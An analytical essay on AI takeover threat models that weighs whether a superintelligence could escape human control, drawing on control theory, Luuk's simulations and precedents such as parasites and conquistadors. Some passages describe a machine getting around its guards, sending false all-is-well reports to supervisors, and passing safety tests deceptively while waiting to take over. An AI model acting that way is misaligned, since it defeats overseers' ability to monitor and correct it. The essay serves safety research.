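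Müller and Cannon object that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. They think a machine would need general intelligence to escape human control, which in humans includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and change them. The orthogonality thesis, however, assumes only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to given ends. A machine with general intelligence might realise that making paperclips is pointless, and they doubt that one with only instrumental intelligence would be intelligent enough to take over.

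But a machine could think about its goals without giving them up. A chess program that understood ethics deeply might know that people consider chess unimportant and still care only about winning. Reflection changes someone's goals only if they already care about something it bears on, such as being consistent or treating others fairly. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence is purely instrumental, yet it covers planning, science and persuasion. That seems to be enough for every premise of the argument, so Müller and Cannon's objection shows that writers should define intelligence carefully but not that the argument fails.

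### Would the smarter side prevail?

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a conflict with superintelligence to a game against the best chess program. A beginner can confidently expect to lose but can't predict the program's moves, because anyone who could would play as well as it does. Yudkowsky and Soares think people should similarly expect that a superintelligence would defeat them, even though they can't know how.

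Aguirre relies more on differences in speed. In *Control Inversion*, he imagines a chief executive who experiences time so slowly that her employees do 50 days' work in what feels to her like one day. By the time she has read a report, they have finished the project it describes and begun others that depend on it. They would have to simplify everything for her, and even loyal employees would soon find it easier to make decisions without her. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI that the essay touches on some of the hardest parts of AI safety.

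Aguirre defines meaningful human control as the ability to understand a system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that people would lose this control over a superintelligence for three reasons. It would outmanoeuvre them if its goals differed from theirs. Even if its goals were good, it would be so much faster and more complex than people that control would be impossible or meaningless. Competition would also push companies and governments to delegate decisions to it.

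The slow-executive analogy shows well how someone can lose understanding while nominally in charge, but people can keep some kinds of control without the others. A patient can't follow everything a surgeon does, but can refuse the operation. Similarly, someone who understood very little about a superintelligence might be able to cut off its electricity. That would protect them only if they could tell when to do it and the machine hadn't already found a way to prevent it. So Aguirre shows that control would be fragile, but the analogy doesn't support his claim that it is essentially unattainable.

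In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Aguirre also argues that machines could form larger and more effective groups than people can. Identical copies of a program could share everything they learn, and might trust each other completely if they all had the same goal. Bostrom similarly argues that a government planning a coup has to worry that one of its officers will warn the opposition, but a program planning with its own copies might not. However, copies would also share their weaknesses, so if people found an input that reliably confused one, it would probably confuse them all. And if each copy cared most about its own survival, they might compete with each other as people do.

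*Precedents for the Unprecedented* argues from history that a much smarter and better organised agent usually reshapes its surroundings to suit itself, and that better planning, persuasion and coordination would give machines leverage over institutions. The historical claim may be true of organised groups, but they have usually had more weapons and wealth as well as better plans, so it is hard to tell how much intelligence contributed.

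The distinction between intelligence and power is central to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, matters more. Humans have become powerful mainly through technology, and AI could increase their power further. People can also limit the power they give to machines by giving a program access only to what it needs for its task, monitoring it and installing devices that stop it automatically if something goes wrong. Banks and power stations already do this with ordinary software.

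The best objection to this argument is probably that intelligence isn't enough without the means to use it. Even a perfect chess player can't win with only a king. In the game of chicken, a player who reasons better than her opponent can still be the one who has to swerve. A superintelligence with no connection to the outside world might be able to do little more than answer questions.

But intelligence can also be used to gain power. A machine that answers questions can persuade people, and one that understands software better than its guards may find a way around their restrictions. A clever prisoner might befriend a guard, whereas the rules of chess give a player with only a king no way to gain a queen. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that machines will become much more persuasive than people, or much better at predicting events such as elections. If they are wrong about persuasion, limits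 on what a machine can access will be less secure.

People also have to maintain these limits even when removing them would be profitable. A company that lets a program make purchases without approval may grow faster than one that checks every order. So the dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor is also about how people and companies will behave. Their approach could work well if people apply it consistently, but if some people are careless, a machine could take over without having to defeat a careful opponent.

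### Where the disagreement lies

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about the risks of AI. They found 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk and 106 pessimistic ones. The models compared 9,182 pairs of opposing arguments by different speakers, classified 82% of the pairs as contradictory, and traced the contradictions to their roots. The table compares how often each kind of claim was at the root of a contradiction with how often it appeared in the arguments.

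| Kind of claim | Share of root disagreements | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| What is true now | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| What is good or bad | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Speakers disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes, and otherwise about definitions. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable, but LeCun thinks machines will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee control over a system that keeps modifying itself. They also disagree about whether other AI systems could make failures recoverable, and whether the countermeasures people have found to earlier technologies are reassuring. Yampolskiy replies that people would have no second chance after extinction.

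The results are limited because podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts and language models can misunderstand people. Two human reviewers approved 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they were checking whether the models had reported the arguments accurately, which is easier than finding the root of a disagreement. Still, an earlier project in which opposing experts talked to each other for months also found that they disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts. The discussions did little to change their minds.

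This suggests that Müller and Cannon's point about definitions is a small part of the public dispute, though speakers often leave their definitions unstated. Pinker's objection is a larger part. In six of the optimistic arguments, speakers claimed that machines lack dangerous drives because people design them, and in ten they relied on the claim that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future.

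### What evidence would bear on the premises

Mathematics can help show that power is useful for many goals, but whether actual machines will seek it is an empirical question, as is the truth of the other three premises.

Measuring how much research each improvement takes could provide evidence about whether machines will far exceed people. Good's prediction would gain support if improvements kept speeding up while the number of researchers and the supply of computers stayed constant. A slowdown in improvements even as AI did more of the research would support Thorstad.

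Researchers can look for power-seeking by giving a machine a task that would be easier with extra money or access that nobody has authorised it to obtain. Aguirre says current systems already show power-seeking, deception and resistance to shutdown. If more capable systems behaved this way more often, even after training to prevent it, that would be strong evidence for the argument. LeCun's confidence in engineers would look more reasonable if the behaviour appeared only when experimenters had practically asked for it and disappeared with ordinary corrections.

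Researchers could test whether the smarter side prevails by varying what each side has to work with, for example by giving the weaker player more time, more money or the right to stop the contest. If small advantages like these regularly outweighed large differences in ability, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. If the stronger player usually found a way around them, people would have less reason to rely on limiting a machine's access.

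Good behaviour is less informative than bad behaviour. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be trustworthy or to be waiting for a chance to take over. Suppose also that a trustworthy machine always passes a safety test, and that one that is waiting passes 99% of the time because it predicts that it would lose a fight. Passing raises the chance that the machine is trustworthy only from 50% to 50.3%, while failing proves that it isn't. Tests would be much more informative if researchers could inspect a machine's reasoning, or put it in situations where it wrongly predicted that it could win.

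## What mathematics says about control through information

Mathematicians and engineers have proved several limits on how far information can help a controller, and these limits apply however intelligent the controller is. They matter here because the premise that the smarter side prevails rests partly on the idea that a machine that gathers more information than people do, and uses it better, should also be better at steering events.

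### Having enough responses

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described one such limit in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). *Ashby Ch 11*, a later retelling of his chapter on this limit, begins with a game. Player D, for disturbance, picks a row in the table below. Player R, for regulator, sees the row and picks a column. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome.

| | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
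|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance 1 | b | a | c |
| Disturbance 2 | a | c | b |
| Disturbance 3 | c | b | a |

R can get *a* every time by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. R can also get *b* every time, or *c*, so a player who can keep the outcome constant in this game can also choose what it is. Without column γ, R can at best limit the outcome to two letters, and with only column α, R has no influence on it.

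No letter appears twice in the same column, so R needs a different response to each disturbance to keep getting the same letter. If there are d disturbances and r responses, each outcome can come from at most r disturbances, so there must be at least d/r outcomes. Ashby measured variety by the logarithm of the number of possibilities, which turns the division into a subtraction:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R),

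where E is the outcome. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. For example, a regulator with 10 responses to 1,000 disturbances leaves at least 9.97 − 3.32 = 6.64 bits of variety, or 100 outcomes. To leave only one outcome, it needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety.

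Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* subtracts another term for buffering, which absorbs disturbances without any response, as thick walls do when the weather changes. The companion page, *The Law of Requisite Knowledge*, adds that the regulator must also know which response to choose. If R picked columns at random, *a* would come up only a third of the time. Intelligence helps here because a regulator that learns and predicts well is more likely to choose the right response.

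Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law "a limited tautology" and says that many cases contradict it. A roof, for example, keeps out rain, snow and hail with a single response. Someone could save the law by counting all three as one disturbance, but then it would be true by definition. The counting argument is sound for tables like the one above, but in many real situations one response can handle several disturbances, as the roof does.

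A machine may be able to do far more things than its supervisors could ever answer one by one, but an off switch lets them answer many of those things with a single response. Cutting the power stops a trading program whether it is buying too much, selling too much or doing something nobody understands. People can also reduce the variety they face by limiting the machine's commands. A machine with 16 permitted commands has 4 bits of variety at each step, however clever it is. But ten commands in a row give it 40 bits, or about a trillion possible sequences, so a short list of permitted commands restricts a machine less than it seems to.

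The law also limits machines. Controlling everything that billions of people do would require an enormous variety of responses, but a machine wouldn't need to control everything. An extortioner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma fixes the ratio between two players' surpluses with only four probabilities, whatever the opponent does. Similarly, a machine that could cut off a country's electricity would need very few responses to have great power over the people there.

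### Whether a controller needs a model

In 1970, Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant made a bolder claim in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. One of their examples is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The state of the system includes the bird's path and the wind, the hunter's response is how he aims, and the outcome is where the shot goes. They counted a regulator as successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. They measured unpredictability by entropy,

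H(Z) = −Σ p(z) × log₂ p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is 0 if one outcome is certain and 1 bit for a fair coin toss.

Their theorem is that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same state in the same way. Suppose that in one wind the hunter sometimes aims in a way that leads to outcome 1 and sometimes in a way that leads to outcome 2. Overall, these outcomes have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so the entropy is 0.97 bits. If aiming more consistently changed the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the entropy would fall to 0.88 bits, so the hunter can't have been one of the best regulators. All of a best regulator's responses to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it does no worse by keeping only one. Its response is then a function of the state, which is what Conant and Ashby meant by a model. They concluded that a brain must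 model its environment to be a successful and efficient regulator.

The proof shows much less than that. John Wentworth points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that a regulator that copied the state would count as a model of it. A brick holding a door open would also count, since it responds to every gust in the same way. The proof also assumes that the regulator observes the state perfectly, so the regulator never has to infer anything. Conant and Ashby admitted that some of the best regulators aren't models, though they considered these unnecessarily complex.

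Predictable outcomes can also be bad. A reader commenting on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* imagined a city whose streets tend to fill with rubbish. Cleaning them works only some of the time, so a regulator that does nothing makes the outcome more predictable and counts as the better regulator. Wentworth replied that one can choose what to measure so that the most predictable outcome is also the best. That works mathematically, but Conant and Ashby didn't choose their measure this way.

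*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) says that the good regulator theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version with weaker assumptions. In this version, an agent is a good regulator if, from at least one starting point, the agent and its surroundings stay within a set of good states forever. An observer can then always interpret the agent as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them in response to what it senses. But these beliefs may be trivial, and a different observer might attribute different ones. This explains how some simple robots do their tasks without any obvious model.

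Wentworth's own version is more useful because it describes when a regulator has to store a model. The regulator receives information about a system and stores only as much as it needs. It is then given one of many possible problems and has to make the best possible decision. A taxi driver has to learn the map because she doesn't know where the next passenger will want to go, while a bus driver on a fixed route can memorise the turns. If the possible problems are varied enough, the regulator has to keep all the information it received about the system's state.

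A machine could therefore control people in a narrow way without understanding them, just as people could cut off a machine's electricity without understanding it. But people who must steer a machine through many situations they can't foresee are like the taxi driver and need a good model of it. This partly supports Aguirre's view that control requires understanding, at least for the more demanding kinds of control.

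### What one bit of information can do

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved how much a controller can gain by observing a system. They compare open-loop control, in which the controller acts without looking, with closed-loop control, in which it looks first. Their result is

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X; C).

ΔH(closed) is the largest reduction in the system's entropy that the controller can achieve when it observes the system, and ΔH(open) is the largest it can achieve without observing it. I(X; C) is the mutual information between the system X and the controller C, which is the number of bits the controller has learned about the system's state. Each bit it learns therefore lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

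The proof treats the system, the controller and their surroundings as one closed whole whose total entropy can't change. The system can become more orderly only if something else becomes less orderly, or if the controller already has information about the system.

For example, suppose a coin lies under a cup, and a robot can either leave it or turn it over. If the robot can't look, the coin is as likely to be heads as tails whatever the robot does. If it can look, it can always leave the coin showing heads, so one bit of information removes one bit of entropy. If its camera is right 90% of the time, the robot learns 0.53 bits. It can then leave the coin showing heads 90% of the time. The remaining entropy is 0.47 bits, so the robot has removed 0.53 bits, exactly as much as it learned. But if the robot could put down a new coin showing heads, it wouldn't need to look. Switching off a machine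 is similar, because it works whatever the machine was doing.

The theorem also implies that a controller that removes ten more bits of uncertainty than any controller could without observing the system must have learned at least ten bits about it. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025) therefore uses the theorem to ask whether anything that reliably brings about an outcome must model its environment. The theorem is a sounder basis for Conant and Ashby's idea than their own proof, though ten bits of information need not amount to much of a model.

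The bound can severely limit human supervisors. Suppose a machine chooses among a million equally likely options every hour, which is about 20 bits, and its supervisor sees one of 32 status codes, which carries at most 5 bits. Unless fixed rules already limit the machine, at least 15 bits of uncertainty remain, equivalent to about 32,000 options. The codes also carry information only if they depend on what the machine is doing. If the machine always reports that all is well, the supervisor learns nothing from any number of reports.

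But bits measure uncertainty, not importance. If a house has a one-in-10,000 chance of catching fire each day, a perfect smoke alarm provides only about 0.0015 bits a day, yet it can save everyone inside. Supervisors may therefore need little information if it is the right information and they can trust it.

A machine that read everyone's messages could gather far more information than any person, so the bound would allow it far more control. But the bound is only a maximum, and the machine would also need effective ways to act. In a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd separate these two requirements by treating a controller as a sensor, which gathers information, and an actuator, which acts. Intelligence can help a controller make better use of its information, but it can't raise control above the bound.

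### How far ahead anyone can predict

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. Touchette and Lloyd describe this with a number λ, the Lyapunov exponent. On average, each step multiplies the uncertainty about the system's state by 2^λ. If a forecaster starts with an error e and can tolerate an error of E, the forecast stays useful for about

log₂(E/e)/λ steps.

Suppose λ is 1, so that errors double at each step. A forecaster whose first measurement is a thousand times more precise than the forecast needs to be can see about 10 steps ahead. Each further thousandfold improvement in the measurement adds only log₂(1,000), or about 10, more steps. If each step were two days, a forecaster whose instruments were a million times more precise than a rival's would see only about 40 days further ahead.

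The researcher Jeffrey Heninger, and separately the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, have used limits of this kind to argue against the idea that a machine could outplan everyone. If elections, markets and wars are even partly chaotic, a machine with vastly better data might not predict them much further ahead than people can. A detailed twenty-year plan to take over the world would then go wrong early on, however clever the planner was.

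However, control often requires feedback rather than long forecasts. A sailor can cross an ocean without predicting each wave, by correcting the boat's course after it drifts. Touchette and Lloyd work through a mathematical example, the equation

x(next) = r × x × (1 − x),

which can serve as a simple model of an animal population that grows and crashes. For some values of r, the population is chaotic. A controller can still keep x close to a chosen value by watching it and changing r slightly whenever x comes near. To hold x within an interval of a given width, it has to learn at least λ bits at each step. If λ is 1, that can be as little as which half of the interval x is in.

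Forecasting this system 100 steps ahead would require 100 bits at the start, which means measuring x to about one part in 10³⁰, more precisely than any instrument can. Feedback uses the same 100 bits but gathers them one at a time, which is easy. Conant and Ashby called feedback that waits for an error inferior, because the regulator can respond only after the error happens. A cow avoids this delay by sensing cold air on its skin and warming itself before its blood cools. But nobody can anticipate a disturbance beyond the forecast horizon, so feedback is the only method left.

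Chaos is therefore a good argument against a machine that makes one long plan and carries it out without checking the results, but a weak one against a machine that keeps measuring and adjusting. A supervisor who could look at the chaotic population only once every ten steps would have to measure it about a thousand times more finely than the range in which she wanted to keep it. A faster machine could manage with much cruder measurements, so speed is an advantage in control, much as Wiener feared. Nor does chaos protect people everywhere, because many things aren't chaotic on the timescales that matter. A locked door usually stays locked, and astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead.

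### A model of intelligence, knowledge and permission

None of these results include the time it takes to learn something new. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer, puts that at the centre of *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. Luuk scores an agent's intelligence I, its relevant knowledge K and its control C from 0 to 1. Control here means the actions that the agent is permitted and able to take. Its impact on the world is then

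IKC + KC + C.

The first term is what it achieves by discovering things, the second what it achieves by following known procedures, and the third what it achieves through authority alone. For example, Luuk thinks Archimedes couldn't have discovered relativity, however brilliant he was, because he lacked the next two thousand years of observations and mathematics. By contrast, a leader of ordinary ability who inherits an autocratic state can do enormous harm.

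The formula is the same as C × (1 + K + IK). Doubling an agent's permitted actions therefore always doubles its impact, but raising its intelligence from 0 to 1 increases its impact by half at most, even with perfect knowledge. The formula is built on the assumption that permission matters more than intelligence, so it can't be evidence for that conclusion. Luuk presents it as an accounting device, not a measured law. It also describes a single moment, so it leaves out how an intelligent agent could use its intelligence to gain knowledge and permission later.

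Luuk's argument about speed is more informative. Suppose an agent is looking for useful ideas, and a fraction r of the available ideas would work. With probability β, which represents its intelligence, the agent picks the best idea. Otherwise it picks one at random. Its chance of picking an idea that works is

π(β) = β + (1 − β) × r.

On average it needs 1/π(β) tests to find one, so the more intelligent of two agents is faster by a factor of

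M = [β₁ + (1 − β₁) × r] / [β₂ + (1 − β₂) × r],

where β₁ is the higher intelligence and β₂ the lower. If every idea works, r is 1 and M is 1, so intelligence makes no difference. As useful ideas become rarer, M rises towards β₁/β₂ but never exceeds it. For example, if β₁ is 0.9, β₂ is 0.1 and one idea in twenty works, the more intelligent agent is 0.905/0.145, or about 6.2, times as fast. It could never be more than 9 times as fast.

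Luuk then simulated agents that work through 100 linked ideas, some of which they can test only after confirming others. Most versions included many useless ideas, and every test took time whether or not the idea worked. In some versions, ten key ideas required authorisation, so testing each one took 20 times as long in the digital setting and 5 times as long in the physical one. The table shows how long agents with β = 0.1 and β = 0.9 took to make all the progress they could, averaged over 100 runs.

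| Setting | β = 0.1 | β = 0.9 | Gain from intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most ideas already known, no useless ones added | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 times |
| Most ideas already known, many useless ones | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 times |
| Digital, quick tests | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Digital, with authorisations | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical, slow tests | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, with authorisations | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

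The gain was large only when agents had many useless ideas to avoid. Even a large gain didn't mean fast progress, because in the physical setting the very intelligent agent still had to wait for slow experiments. Luuk accepts that this delay offers little protection in purely digital areas, such as finding flaws in software, where tests can be quick.

Authorisations slowed the more intelligent agent more, because it wasted so little time otherwise, but it still finished well ahead. In the digital setting, its lead grew from about 80 units of time to about 95. Even if only the more intelligent agent had needed authorisation, it would have finished in 51.5 units, while its rival took 90.3. So authorisations like these give people more time to notice a problem, but they don't remove the advantage of intelligence.

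### Same ideas, same cost per test

The ninefold limit also depends on the numbers Luuk chose for the two agents. Nobody has measured β for people or for a superintelligence. If the less intelligent agent's β were 0.0009 instead of 0.1, the limit would be 1,000, and in the simulations the gain reached 82.

A more important assumption is that a test takes the same time whoever runs it. Luuk considers this the model's strongest assumption, and argues that a better way of testing would itself need testing. That is true, but an agent has to develop the method only once. In the physical setting, the more intelligent agent needed about ten tests of 100 units of time each. Suppose it first spent 300 units developing a method that cut each test to 10 units. It would then finish in about 400 units instead of 979, making it roughly 22 times as fast as its rival, compared with the supposed limit of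 9. An agent could also exceed the limit by testing several ideas in one experiment.

Luuk also assumes that all the agents choose from the same ideas. In the simulations, they all eventually made about the same amount of progress, so intelligence affected only how soon they got there. This assumption is reasonable for comparing two chemists with the same training, but not a chemist and a chimpanzee. The chimpanzee will never think of most of the chemist's ideas, so giving it more time to run tests won't help it catch up. If a superintelligence could think of ideas that people can't, there would be no fixed limit on how much faster it could be.

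Luuk's model therefore gives good reason to expect that slow experiments and required permissions would delay a machine, especially one that needs new discoveries about the physical world. But the ninefold limit holds only if the machine chooses from the same ideas as people and can't find a quicker way to test them, and finding better ideas and quicker tests is a large part of what people mean by intelligence in a scientist.

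## Who controls whom in nature and society

The theorems about control and Luuk's model describe simplified agents. Biologists and historians have recorded real cases in which one party controls another, and in some of them the two differ greatly in intelligence.

### Humans and gorillas

Stuart Russell named the worry about building something smarter than ourselves the "gorilla problem". In *Human Compatible* (2019), quoted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, he writes that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human lineage about ten million years ago, and asks how gorillas feel about it now. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he argues that intelligence gives people power over other species, so if they build machines with superhuman intelligence, they will have to keep power over those machines forever.

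He defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. People clearly have this power over gorillas. By the 1980s, hunting and farming had left only about 600 mountain gorillas. Governments and charities then paid for rangers and vets, and by 2018 there were more than 1,000. Both the fall and the recovery depended on what people wanted. The farmers wanted land and weren't steering the gorillas towards any chosen state, so the fall wasn't control in the strict sense, but the effect on the gorillas was the same.

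It is less clear that individual brainpower explains this. The Taipei Times (2024) attributes human domination to bigger brains, and a human brain is nearly three times the size of a gorilla's. But for most of the time that people have had brains of this size, they were too few to threaten gorillas much. Farms, guns and logging roads changed that, while human brains stayed about the same size.

### Toddlers and apes

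In 2007, the psychologist Esther Herrmann and her colleagues tested whether people are better than apes at reasoning in general. They gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but hadn't started school. *The lemur baseline*, which reuses the tests, describes 16 tasks. Ten were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden object, comparing quantities and choosing a tool. Six were social, such as understanding a pointing finger, noticing whether a person was paying attention and copying a solution a person had demonstrated.

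On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees each got about 68% right, and the orangutans got 59%. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right, while both kinds of ape got only about a third. If people's advantage came from better general reasoning, the children should have led on both. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that Herrmann and her colleagues took their results as evidence against that explanation.

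The equal scores on physical tasks are weaker evidence than they look. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children's brains still had a lot of growing to do. The tests may also be too coarse to distinguish species that differ in intelligence. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons, which have much smaller brains than apes, got largely similar results to apes on the same tests.

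The social gap may also be partly an artefact, since the apes had to interpret a member of another species. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes experiments in which chimpanzees looked towards the place where someone wrongly believed an object was hidden, as if they understood the mistake. But the anthropologist Joseph Henrich reports that most of the children got full marks on the copying task, while most of the apes got none.

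### Accumulated culture

Henrich thinks copying is the main reason humans dominate other animals. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he argues that people are not especially good at surviving by their own wits and depend on tools and habits that earlier generations gradually improved. In 1861, the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies in the Australian interior. They ate nardoo, a fern that made up part of the local Yandruwandha people's diet, but skipped some of the steps that make it safe. The fern probably destroyed their vitamin B1, and they wasted away while eating several pounds of it a day.

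Henrich also gives a simple model. A population of Geniuses can each make a certain invention with probability 0.1 in a lifetime, but each has only one friend to learn from. The Butterflies succeed alone with probability 0.001, but each has ten friends. A friend who has the invention passes it on half the time. If a is the chance of inventing it alone and n is the number of friends, the share p of people who have the invention settles where

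p = a + (1 − a) × [1 − (1 − p/2)^n].

For the Geniuses, p is only 18%. For the Butterflies it is 99.9%, though they are a hundred times worse at inventing.

Still, a group can't accumulate much knowledge unless its members are intelligent enough to learn from each other. Chimpanzees raised in human homes picked up very little human culture. Intelligence and the ability to learn from others may also evolve together. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared zoo orangutans living in similar conditions and found that Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild, solved problems better than the more solitary Bornean ones.

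Henrich's argument changes the explanation of human dominance but offers little reassurance about machines. If he is right, a brilliant machine without culture might be no more dangerous than a lone genius in the desert. But machines can share what they learn, and they can start with what humans have already learned. Russell expects every general-purpose AI system to have access to all human knowledge and skills. Such systems would resemble Geniuses with ten friends. In Henrich's model, if each generation learns from the last, it takes seven generations for 99% of Butterflies to have the invention, but only four for Geniuses with ten friends.

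### Parasites that steer their hosts

Some parasites control hosts that are far more intelligent than they are. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps* has no nervous system, but it makes carpenter ants leave their usual paths, bite into the underside of a leaf and die there. In 2009, Sandra Andersen and her colleagues reported that the dead ants in a Thai forest hung about 25 centimetres above the ground. When the researchers moved some of them to the canopy or the forest floor, the fungus failed to develop normally. Later research found fungal cells throughout the ants' bodies and around their muscles, but not in their brains.

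This comes close to control as defined here, because the fungus brings ants from many starting points to the same narrow range of places. But the fungus didn't choose those places. Its method evolved by trial and error over a very long time, and each fungus inherits it, like a "dumb" player in Stahl's model who inherits the right move. The fungus also often can't steer ants of a species it hasn't adapted to.

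Other parasites only change the odds that their host does what benefits them. A fluke that lives on the brains of Californian killifish needs a bird to eat the fish. Kevin Lafferty and Kimo Morris found in 1996 that infected fish made conspicuous movements about four times as often as healthy ones, and that birds were 10 to 30 times as likely to eat them. Many infected fish still escape.

In both cases, the parasite acts directly on the host's body, so the host's intelligence is of little use. This is mildly encouraging for people who want to control cleverer machines, since developers can also directly change what produces a machine's behaviour. But parasites had millions of generations to find a method that works, and countless individual failures did their species no harm. An ant also could not study the fungus and invent a treatment, as people did with a vaccine for rabies.

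### Babies and their parents

In 2025, Geoffrey Hinton said that the only model he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. A baby understands very little, but its crying can get its parents out of bed at night because they care about the baby and find the sound hard to bear.

A crying baby controls a small range of states, such as being fed, warm or held. It keeps crying until it gets them, so it even corrects for disturbances. Its parents let it direct some of these smaller goals but keep control of the larger ones, such as where the family lives and whether the baby has a vaccination that it would certainly refuse.

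A baby's influence over its parents also depends on what they already want. Parents in many societies have abandoned or killed unwanted babies, and crying sometimes provokes an exhausted adult to violence. The example shows that an intelligent being can serve a weaker one's needs if it cares about that weaker being. It doesn't show how to make a machine care, which Yudkowsky and Soares think people are likely to get wrong.

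### Politicians and chief executives

Differences in intelligence between adults are much smaller but measurable. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) matched the conscription test scores of Swedish men born between 1951 and 1980 to records of everyone who stood for municipal or national office. *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) did the same for 26,000 chief executives. The table converts their results to the IQ scale, assuming that scores follow a normal distribution.

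| | Approximate IQ | Share of men who score higher |
|---|---|---|
| Average mayor | 110 | 25% |
| Average member of parliament | 113 | 20% |
| Median chief executive of a large company | 114 | 17% |

Family background doesn't explain most of the politicians' advantage. Elected politicians' lead over their own siblings was 70% as large as their lead over the population. But about one Swedish man in five is more intelligent than the average member of parliament and still has to obey parliament's laws. Of the groups that Dal Bó and colleagues compared, doctors scored highest for intelligence, followed by academic economists and political scientists. The academics had some of the lowest scores for leadership, which military psychologists judged from interviews about traits such as emotional stability and social maturity.

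The results for business are similar. Adams and colleagues found that this kind of personality assessment predicted who became a chief executive better than intelligence did. They also found that many male managers had a better combination of intelligence, personality and height than the median large-company chief executive, but never got such a job during the seven years of the study. These managers outnumbered large-company chief executives by more than a hundred to one. Heirs who ran their family's firm had lower scores than other chief executives, and their power came from owning the company.

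Intelligence helps people reach powerful positions, then, but the power comes with the position, as it does for Luuk's autocrat of ordinary ability.

### When a leader is too clever

Greater intelligence may even reduce a leader's influence. In *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017) studied 379 middle managers, mostly from seven multinational companies, and had intelligence scores for 171 of them. Followers, colleagues and bosses rated how well the managers led. The ratings peaked at an IQ of about 120 and were clearly falling by 128.

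Dean Simonton had predicted a peak of this kind in 1985. He supposed that people can follow a leader who is up to one standard deviation cleverer than they are, and that anyone cleverer than the leader is a potential critic. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which a leader exceeds the group's average, and Φ(z) the share of the group who score below that. The leader's influence is then

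[Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1)] − [1 − Φ(z)].

The first bracket counts the people who are less intelligent than the leader but still understand, and the second counts the critics. The expression is largest when z = ½ + ln 2, or about 1.2, which is 18 IQ points above the group's average. Antonakis and colleagues assumed an average of about 106 for the managers' subordinates and so expected a peak at 124, close to the peak they found.

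These were ratings, not measures of what the managers achieved. Antonakis told the University of Lausanne that a very high IQ should be less of a problem in strategic jobs, where people judge a leader mainly on results. There were also only 171 scores, so probably few managers were far above the peak.

The formula shows why applying such findings to machines would be risky. Under the formula, a leader whose intelligence is three standard deviations above the group's average has only a tenth of the peak influence, and a superintelligence would have practically none. But Simonton assumed that clever leaders don't simplify what they say, because doing so might seem condescending. A machine could tailor its explanation to each listener's level.

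Extending a straight line gives the opposite prediction. Earlier studies put the correlation between leaders' intelligence and ratings of their effectiveness at 0.17. At that correlation, the more intelligent of two leaders 15 IQ points apart will get the better rating only about 55% of the time. If the line continued, a leader with a 300-point advantage would get the better rating more than 99% of the time. Data on people can't settle which prediction is right, because nobody is that far above anyone else. An IQ of 400 doesn't have a clear meaning either, since the scale ranks people against other people. Human data also leave out some of the advantages a machine might have, because even the cleverest person alive has one body, needs sleep and can't make copies of herself.

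### The conquistadors

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that a machine could take over without starting with more power than everyone else combined. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses, and within about two years he had defeated the Aztec empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized major ports around the Indian Ocean from opponents who sometimes had more cannons than he did.

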